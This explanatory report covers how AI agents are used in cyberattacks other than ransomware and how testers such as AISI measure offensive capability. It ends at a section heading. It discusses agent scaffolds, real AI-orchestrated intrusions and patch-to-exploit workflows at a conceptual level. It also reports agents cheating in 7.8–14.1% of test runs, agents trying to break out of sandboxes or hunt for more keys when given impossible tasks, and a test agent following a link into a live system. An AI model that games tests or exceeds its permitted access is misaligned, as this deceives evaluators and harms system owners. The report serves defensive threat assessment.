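# What AI agents can do in cyberattacks other than ransomware, and how defenders assess the threat

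## How a cyberattack is built and what an AI agent adds

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, control, copy from or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Most serious attacks take many steps. The attacker studies an organisation, gets into one of its machines, moves from there to the machines that matter, and then steals something, spies or causes damage. Skilled people have done this by hand for decades, using software for the repetitive parts. In penetration testing, organisations pay such people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

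Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, entered this work in 2023. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) dates the first research paper on the subject, which came from Happe's own group, to July 2023. Two years earlier, Mirsky and colleagues had judged AI too immature to produce agents that could attack without human supervision. By November 2026, the FBI was warning companies about such software. Its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a tool that turns goals in plain language into commands that agents carry out.

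### One turn of the loop

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or a browser, reads the result and chooses again.

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of Tarnbeck, an invented company that makes pumps for waterworks and employs 400 people. Tarnbeck has a website where customers log in, an office network, a file server full of pump designs, a factory with industrial controllers, and a monitoring program that it sends to the waterworks that buy its pumps.

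The attacker types in a goal, which is to find a way into Tarnbeck's customer portal. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, gives the model that goal and a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes text that includes the name of a tool and a use for it, such as a survey of which Tarnbeck machines respond to connections from the internet. The model cannot run tools itself, so the scaffold runs the survey and adds the result to the text. The model reads the whole text again, including the result that shows an old file-transfer server responding next to the portal, and requests a search for published flaws in that server's software. If the search finds nothing, the model may return to the portal's login page. The loop ends when the model reports success, somebody stops it, or the model uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

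Automated attack software existed before language models, and some of it worked well. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which programs found and exploited flaws with no human help. But as *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out, earlier agents relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly to situations outside them. A language model can read an error message or an unfamiliar manual and try something else.

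Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described such a loop from the target's side in December 2026. AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy servers to attract attackers, and one of them imitated a server that offers tools to AI systems. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), the intruder asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, used the right one to take the planted cloud credentials. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with no syntax errors. It tried five ways of copying out the fake data, and Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that it changed method after each failure. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder switched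 strategy.

AWS concluded with moderate confidence that an AI agent was involved, because the alternatives fit the evidence poorly. A person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have kept the pace but could not have called tools that its author had never seen. This reasoning is decent, but a decoy records only what happens at the target's end. It cannot show what goal somebody gave the agent or rule out that a person guided it during one of the long pauses.

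### From advice to action

A model without tools can still help an attacker by explaining what an error message from Tarnbeck's server means and suggesting what to try. But a person has to type the command, read the output, decide which part matters and copy it back into the chat, so the person's time and understanding limit the operation.

Tool calling removes that bottleneck by letting a model request functions that outside software then runs. By Happe's account, Fang and colleagues were the first to use tool calling in an attack prototype, in February 2024, and their agents found flaws in websites on their own. Later that year Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed a common standard for connecting tools to models, and the number of ready-made connections grew quickly.

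*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic made the group's campaign public in November 2025. The group connected ordinary open-source testing tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model ran commands itself and picked the next ones based on the results, instead of suggesting commands for a person to try.

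A human who receives bad advice may notice the error before acting on it, whereas an agent acts at once. But the agent often detects the error quickly, because a command based on a false assumption tends to fail, and the agent receives that failure as input for its next step. Errors that cause no visible failure are more dangerous for the attacker.

### One agent or several

A single agent keeps everything in one growing text, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Happe gives the typical limit as 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A long intrusion can fill that space with scan results and log files. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that models already had enough knowledge to hack practice machines but lost track of early findings and gave too much weight to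 recent ones. To address this, they added a tree-structured to-do list that stayed in the model's input while the details changed.

A scaffold can also divide the work between a planner and several workers. In an attack on Tarnbeck, the planner would keep track of the goal and the open tasks, and might never touch a Tarnbeck machine. It would send one worker to the customer portal, another to the file-transfer server and a third to collect staff names. Each worker starts with a short instruction and a clean memory, uses tools suited to its job, and returns a summary. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, lists this design among Anthropic's standard patterns as "orchestrator-workers". It has many lawful uses. For example, AWS sells a penetration-testing product in which specialised workers each look for one type of weakness under a time limit. A validation stage then checks their findings.

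In a second study that Happe reviews, Fang and colleagues found that adding a planner to direct the workers improved results sixfold, while specialised workers and background notes each doubled them. Singer and colleagues added a layer between the model and its tools that made the tools simpler to use, and smaller models then managed attacks across several machines. Testing a model without good supporting software can therefore understate what it can do with it. Dividing the work can also introduce errors, because a summary may leave out an important detail and a worker's mistaken report of success enters the plan unchecked.

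Guru and colleagues think that scaffolds will come to separate dangerous attackers from the rest. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The group GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 attack techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques did not explain GTG-1002's score. The researchers attribute it to how the group chained the techniques together. This is only one case, and the score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so a highly automated operation scores higher partly by definition, but the case is still a good reason not to judge attackers by how many techniques they use.

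### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | What the intruder does | At Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information for the attack | Finds the machines that answer from the internet and the names of staff |
| Initial access | Gains a first foothold | Signs in to the portal's server with a password that an employee used elsewhere |
| Privilege escalation | Gains more rights on a system than it had at first | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's |
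| Lateral movement | Goes from one machine or account to others in the same organisation | Moves from the portal's server to the file server |
| Persistence | Secures access that survives restarts, password changes or partial clean-up | Leaves a second way in, in case Tarnbeck closes the first |
| Exfiltration | Copies data out | Sends the customer records to a machine abroad |
| Disruption | Interrupts, alters or destroys systems | Halts the ordering system or the factory |

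Real intrusions seldom follow the order of this table. An intruder on the file server may start reconnaissance again from the inside, and a stolen administrator's password makes privilege escalation unnecessary. But the steps still depend on one another. If an agent succeeded at each of five stages 80% of the time, and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Agents can retry, which improves the odds, but each retry gives Tarnbeck another chance to notice the attack.

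The standard catalogue of these steps is ATT&CK, a public knowledge base that the American non-profit MITRE (2026) builds from observed attacks. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, which is the reason for an action, such as stealing passwords. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Earlier studies count 14 tactics because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two in April 2026.

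The ATT&CK catalogue of attack steps doesn't fully describe what AI agents do. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 actions in their data into its existing categories, but they found no entry for a model that links the stages of an attack and decides in real time where to go next, which is what set GTG-1002 apart. MITRE's October edition added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

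### What the attacker wants

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, so one intrusion can involve both theft and ransomware. Encryption distinguishes ransomware from other attacks. Before that step, a ransomware gang and a spy may do much the same things inside Tarnbeck's systems, and an agent that does those things well is useful to both.

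Attackers differ in what they count as success. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect a ransom. A thief who wants the customer records needs to go unnoticed at least for the hours or days that the copying takes. A spy who wants to read Tarnbeck's designs and bids for the next two years needs patience above all, because one clumsy action can end the operation. The agent in the AWS decoy tried to exfiltrate data five times within minutes, which would suit a hurried thief better than a spy.

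In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker uses Tarnbeck to reach the waterworks, which already trust its monitoring program. To do this, the attacker has to slip a change into the program's next update without anyone at Tarnbeck noticing. How much the attacker gains depends on how many customers install the update.

An intruder who controls Tarnbeck's office network can switch off its computers, but to damage the pumps on the test bench, they must also know which controller runs the pumps and how the safety devices will respond. An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, during the winter of 2025–26 shows how far AI helps with this. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* reports that the attacker, who had no demonstrated expertise in industrial systems, found and pursued a path towards them within hours of entering the office network.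 Dragos, the security firm that analysed the intrusion, concluded in *AI in the Breach* that current models add no new industrial capability but make industrial systems easier for an intruder to see.

### How much of the work the AI does

The loop makes a system an agent, regardless of how closely a person steers it. Definitions vary, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a five-level scale that uses "agent" only for fully autonomous AI, but also notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

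At the lowest level of automation, a human attacker carries out the whole attack on Tarnbeck and uses a chatbot only for advice. At the middle level, agents carry out some of the stages. For example, an agent might survey Tarnbeck's machines overnight and leave a person to pick the target in the morning. At the highest level, a person asks an agent for Tarnbeck's customer records and does nothing more until they arrive.

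Most of the misuse that Guru and colleagues observed was towards the low end. Of the 832 accounts, 69% wanted help building tools, mainly malware, and only 54 used the model for lateral movement. 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so lack of access to an agent doesn't explain this pattern. The balance shifted over the year, with tool building down 12% and searches for accounts on a target's systems up 8.9%.

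GTG-1002 gave AI a much larger role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats Anthropic's estimate that the group automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. According to Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, people worked for at most 20 minutes in the key phases, while Claude worked for several hours. However, share of effort is a poor measure of the AI's independence, because people chose the victims, and that choice takes little time but determines most of what follows.

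In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) has since described a cryptocurrency campaign run with ARTEX in which the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents compromised real systems but earned the operator nothing, so full automation does not guarantee success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research prototypes at the top of its autonomy scale, but this rating reflects how researchers designed the systems and does not measure how often they work.

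### Where the evidence comes from

Tests are the most orderly source. Researchers set an agent a single puzzle, or place it in a cyber range, a simulated network where it can safely attempt a long attack. They know which model they used, how many attempts it made and what each attempt cost. Only tests give proper success rates, or measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Their weakness is that the target may have no security staff to throw the agent out and may resemble published exercises. Happe cites a 2024 benchmark in which models solved challenges similar to ones with public walk-throughs. An agent with that record might do much worse against Tarnbeck's unusual mix of old and new machines.

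Real attacks show that people can use AI agents in cyberattacks outside a laboratory. They provide little evidence of how often such attacks fail, because failed attempts mostly go unreported. Each observer also sees only some of the activity. Anthropic sees misuse of Claude, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no account for any developer to ban or study. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. They found that the share of actors rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within the year, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

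An AI agent can also break into a system without anyone ordering it to. Suppose Tarnbeck hires a firm to test a copy of its portal with an agent, and the agent finds a forgotten connection to the live system and follows it. This is a real break-in, though no attacker was involved. Such a case can show what an agent does against a live system without a criminal guiding it, and the firm probably has a full log. But it happened by accident, under whatever conditions the test left in place, so it can't show how often agents do this. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, told Computertrends that agents in defensive work behave similarly when given an impossible task. They dig themselves in deeper, then start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of the isolated environment or hunting for more keys. This is a practitioner's impression without a count to support it, but it suggests looking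 for such acts first in tests where the agent had no permitted way to succeed.

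## How tests measure an agent's offensive ability

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The simplest tests are puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small isolated system, and the agent passes if it returns the string. The agent might have to break a badly designed cipher or work out what a program does without its source code. Software can mark the answers, so a tester can run each challenge many times and see which skills an agent lacks. But the agent knows from the start that the system has a weakness and roughly where to look, unlike an attacker who comes across Tarnbeck's old file-transfer server.

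Published puzzles also become less reliable as tests once their solutions enter the text that developers train models on. Scores on Cybench, a public set of challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Irregular keeps its own puzzles private so that their solutions stay out of training data. Success on the hardest of these rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, so memorised solutions can't explain the whole rise in scores. Better scaffolds explain part of it, since Irregular changed them along with the models.

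Other tests use real software with a flaw that is already public. The tester points the agent to the flaw and asks it for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 such flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent earns credit at milestones, starting with reaching the flawed code and making it crash, and ending with running any code the attacker chooses.

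The milestones matter because a model can score points on the benchmark without being useful to an attacker who needs to take over a machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart CAISI ran the benchmark on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but reached the last milestone on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

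A known-flaw test resembles an attack on a company that is slow to install patches. It leaves out the search for the flaw and everything the attacker does after using it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks omit much of the complexity of the live systems that organisations depend on.

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got. But the count doesn't show why a run stalled. The agent may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long operation.

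Most of AISI's ranges have had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent scores no worse for being easy to detect. These ranges have also had a path to the goal deliberately built in. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has automated protection and no planted path, though Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no people or AI systems respond to the attack.

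Irregular tests agents on current, off-the-shelf products such as phones, databases and hosted services, with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in September 2026, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the "Elite" group.

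The consultancy Booz Allen found a similar divide between planted and real flaws. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, all nine models scored near the maximum against a planted flaw but zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One real flaw is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check whether a test's flaws were planted before drawing conclusions from a high score.

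### AISI's suite of narrow tasks

AISI's private set of puzzles gives the longest public record of scores on one kind of test. The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need:

- technical non-expert, for somebody such as a data analyst who knows little about security
- apprentice, for one to three years of experience in security
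- practitioner, for three to ten years
- expert, for more than ten years

The best models solved under 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and around half by 2025, the year a model first completed an expert task, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, well above GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference between the top two is within the margin of error, so it doesn't establish which is the better attacker.

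AISI's July 2026 study of token budgets, *More compute, more capability*, mentions in a note that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Average scores hide these declines. Rule-breaking can also inflate scores. AISI found it in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber test runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

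### How researchers calculate a time horizon

A score of 71.4% is hard to interpret because it depends on which tasks the tester included. The time horizon instead measures ability by how long tasks take humans. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to cyber tasks.

Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run the agent on every task several times and record how often it succeeds. Agents tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

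ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The number a sets how good the agent is overall, and b sets how fast its success falls each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the value of t at which p equals the chosen probability.

Suppose an agent has a = 2 and b = 0.8, with t in hours. The curve predicts a 97% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 88% on a one-hour task, 60% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. At 80% success, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or 1.386, and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours. At 50%, the left side is zero and the horizon is 5.7 hours. Two people could therefore correctly quote horizons for the same agent that differ by more than a factor of three, because they used different success rates.

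AISI fits the curve in broadly the same way as METR, using what it calls "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". The penalty discourages extreme values of a and b when there are few data to estimate them from. "Token-censored" presumably means that a success counts only if the agent achieved it within a given token budget, which lets AISI calculate horizons for several budgets from one set of long runs. The larger differences are that AISI's tasks are security puzzles, while METR's are mostly software engineering, and that AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon, while METR is better known for its 50% figure.

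According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. The agent itself could take more or less than 16 minutes. The 80% figure doesn't extend to every hacking task that takes an expert 16 minutes. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

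### How fast the horizon grows

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which assumes a constant doubling time. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing to about 2.8 times its length each year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which gives about 5.9 times a year. Over two years, the November rate would multiply the horizon by 8 and the February rate by about 34.

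These estimates are based on few models, but the later one doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A copy of AISI's publications list saved in late November 2026 shows no update devoted to this question after July.

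Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly five months across five benchmarks. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

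The horizons themselves agree much less well. Peters measured a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025. Lyptus measured about three hours, 30 times as long, for two models released the following February. A five-month doubling time would account for only a factor of three over those eight months, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and how the researchers ran them. Peters, for instance, gave each model only one attempt. A growth rate measured on one suite of tasks has some value, but a trend line through horizons from different suites would be misleading.

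### What moves a score besides the model

The token budget probably matters most. When AISI compares models over time, it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models work under the same limit. It admits that this understates what the newer models can do. AISI reports that the best models in July 2026 had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, but reached 14 hours with 50 million.

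Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore takes the agent about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so an agent can fail them even though it would have succeeded an hour later. Those tasks determine where the curve crosses 80%.

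The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every two and a half months, raising annual growth from 8 times to about 28 times.

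Attackers could afford larger token budgets. In March 2026, the average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, recommends calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong.

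Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on AISI's tasks, so each further gain costs more than the last. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on AISI's ranges, with no sign of a plateau. Based on curves of this kind, METR (2026) suggests that testers can report a score alone if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if it brings large gains.

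The scaffold also affects the result. AISI uses a simple one, which keeps the comparison fair but lowers the scores. According to the title of an article in The Next Web, a cheap piece of software was enough to erase Booz Allen's ranking of models by threat. Defenders can't use a ranking to decide which model to worry about if it disappears when the scaffold changes.

Minor test rules also affect results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on five runs of each of 71 AISI puzzles at up to 50 million tokens. When the record of a run grew too long, the software replaced old parts with summaries. It also told the agent whether it had solved the task, which stops an agent from settling for a wrong answer. A real intruder gets some similar feedback, because a stolen password either works or doesn't, but nobody confirms that the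 intruder copied the right database.

An agent's chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets. If an agent solves a puzzle 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in five attempts. The 83% figure is relevant for an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but the 30% figure applies if Tarnbeck will lock the attacker out after the first mistake.

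Developers' safeguards can make a capable model look incapable, since a refusal counts as a failure. Booz Allen saw one model decline a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do therefore have the safeguards switched off, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The resulting scores don't measure how much help a criminal with an ordinary account would get.

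The human times are another possible source of error, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few of these six have a timed human attempt. If the estimates for these tasks are twice the true times, the longest horizons will be too long by roughly the same factor. The doubling time would be less affected if the error were the same for short and long tasks, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

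### When agents solve everything

Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the agent usually solves and some that it usually fails, so that the data show where success drops below 80%. An agent that solves everything up to the 12-hour task has an 80% horizon somewhere beyond 12 hours, but the results are as consistent with 20 hours as with 2,000. In the equation, the fit keeps improving as the parameter a grows without limit. A penalty on this parameter would produce a finite estimate, but that estimate would reflect the penalty more than the agent's ability.

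AISI had nearly reached this point by May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI says that without a cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. The cap's second purpose is therefore to make strong agents fail often enough to measure. It does this, but the results then partly reflect how efficiently an agent uses tokens.

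GPT-5.5 had a near-perfect record on the longest tasks but scored only 71.4% on expert tasks. Budgets may have differed between the two results, but the time a task takes is also separate from the expertise it requires. A puzzle can take a specialist 40 minutes and still require knowledge that few people have, while an eight-hour task may consist largely of patient work. Human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, and it seems to become less reliable as agents stop failing long tasks merely because of their length. METR makes the related point that many comparisons with people stop being useful once models get very good.

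Making tests harder helps only for a while. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI specialises in these measurements and has early access to the models, so forecasts by people with less information deserve at least as much doubt as its own.

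### How far open-weight models trail

The highest scores so far all belong to closed models, which run on their developers' computers. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download it, and the copies can't be recalled. Defenders can therefore use the time between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open-weight model to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open one and counting the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI puts the overall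 lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The summary rates DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly too highly. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models for cyber work even then. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, but ranges are closer to a real intrusion than puzzles are.

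The open models were cheaper to run. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts might prefer 70 attempts with a weaker model to one with a stronger model for the same price, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if the weaker model always stalled at the same step.

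AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether future open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its comparison covers open models that had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before those jumps. A lag in months also doesn't measure how large the difference in ability is. Four months of progress may be harder to make up if they include a sudden improvement than if progress was slow.

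Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but remained well below the best closed models. This result is inconclusive because Mythos Preview had appeared only three months earlier, so an open model could fall short of it in July without breaking the pattern.

In December 2026, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless cited AISI's work to put open models 4 to 6 months behind, and concluded that they would probably match the cyber abilities of the Astra models during 2027, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 6 months would put an open equivalent in the first quarter of 2027. Haigh's forecast allows for several more months, which seems wise because there is little evidence about how long open models take to catch up after a jump this large.

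## Finding flaws and getting in

### Four routes to a first foothold

An attacker who wants Tarnbeck's customer records needs initial access to one of its systems, and there are four common ways to get it. The old file-transfer server may have an n-day, a publicly known flaw with a patch that Tarnbeck hasn't installed yet. It may instead have a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet, often because the software's maker doesn't know about it. The attacker can also sign in with a stolen password. Or they can deceive an employee, usually through phishing, a message that persuades the reader to give up a password or run a malicious program.

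Agents are best suited to attacking flaws in software that faces the internet. The server responds to every attempt, so an agent can read the error, adjust its exploit and try again. An operator can also run many agents against many companies at once. The agent doesn't need to write the exploit itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied an agent that accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploit code and tried it. According to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, the first exploit failed because it didn't match the target's configuration, so the agent looked for more valuable targets and found exploit code for a different program. When the agent couldn't get past logins, the human operator took over and attacked other systems by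 conventional means.

Attackers can log in with stolen passwords. An ordinary script can try long lists of them, so agents help more with collecting them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from spring 2026 in which an attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that gathered thousands of credentials in under six hours.

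Most of the evidence on phishing is about preparation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who asked AI models for the staff hierarchies of finance, security and personnel departments, which could help them tailor messages to people with administrator rights. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer. Later in the year, a suspected North Korean group approached cryptocurrency companies through fake recruiter profiles with AI-generated photographs, then sent its targets to fake meeting sites that got them to run malicious scripts. These cases show models doing research and making images. They don't establish that an agent can run the whole deception, or that AI-written messages fool more people than human-written ones.

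### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch is a change to a program's code, and anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them. Suppose an update to Tarnbeck's portal software adds a check that stops customers from opening other people's orders. An attacker who spots the new lines can infer that the old version allows this, and that every company still running it has the same flaw.

Comparing versions is slow work for a person because one update may mix a security fix with hundreds of unrelated changes. The attacker must then work out how to reach the flawed code from outside and write an exploit that works on a real installation. Language models can do much of this reading and drafting. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why Google's researchers think AI helps attackers more with n-days than with zero-days. Looking for a zero-day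 means searching a whole program for a flaw that may not exist, whereas an attacker working on an n-day knows the flaw exists and mainly has to read the two versions and the maker's notes on what changed.

The danger is greatest for software that customers install themselves. A cloud provider can fix a flaw on its own servers without giving anyone the old or new code, but the maker of Tarnbeck's file-transfer server has to send the fix to every customer, including any who are attackers, and then wait for the rest to install it.

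Suppose Tarnbeck installs patches 14 days after release. If attackers need ten days to turn a patch into an exploit, Tarnbeck is exposed to that exploit for four days. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long, even though it patches just as quickly. Some equipment never gets a fix. Danfoss, a maker of refrigeration controllers, said that most of its systems that failed in cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October 2026 were older models that no longer received patches.

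Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers, illustrate how quickly exploits can now be written. Together, the flaws let an outsider without a password run commands on the server. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the security firm Huntress and other researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, the security firm GreyNoise saw a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, and it believes the attackers built their exploits with language models.

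The researchers' result is good evidence that one day can be enough. It doesn't measure how much time the models saved, because nobody timed an equally skilled team working on the same flaws without AI. The attackers' four days are even harder to interpret because other attackers had been exploiting the flaws before disclosure, so a working exploit already existed somewhere. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that a fast exploit doesn't prove that a model carried out every stage.

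Controlled tests show more clearly which exploits models can write. By July 2026, the most capable models could fully exploit about half of the browser flaws in ExploitBench. But unlike an agent in that benchmark, an agent that starts from a patch has to find the flaw itself and then deal with a live target.

An attacker may not have to wait for the patch. In October 2026, a video of an attack on two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an early copy of the repaired code both came out before the official fix. Attackers could therefore start comparing the repaired code with the old version before ordinary users could install the fix. However, hundreds of the supposed exploits that people then posted online didn't work.

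### The zero-day that Google attributes to AI

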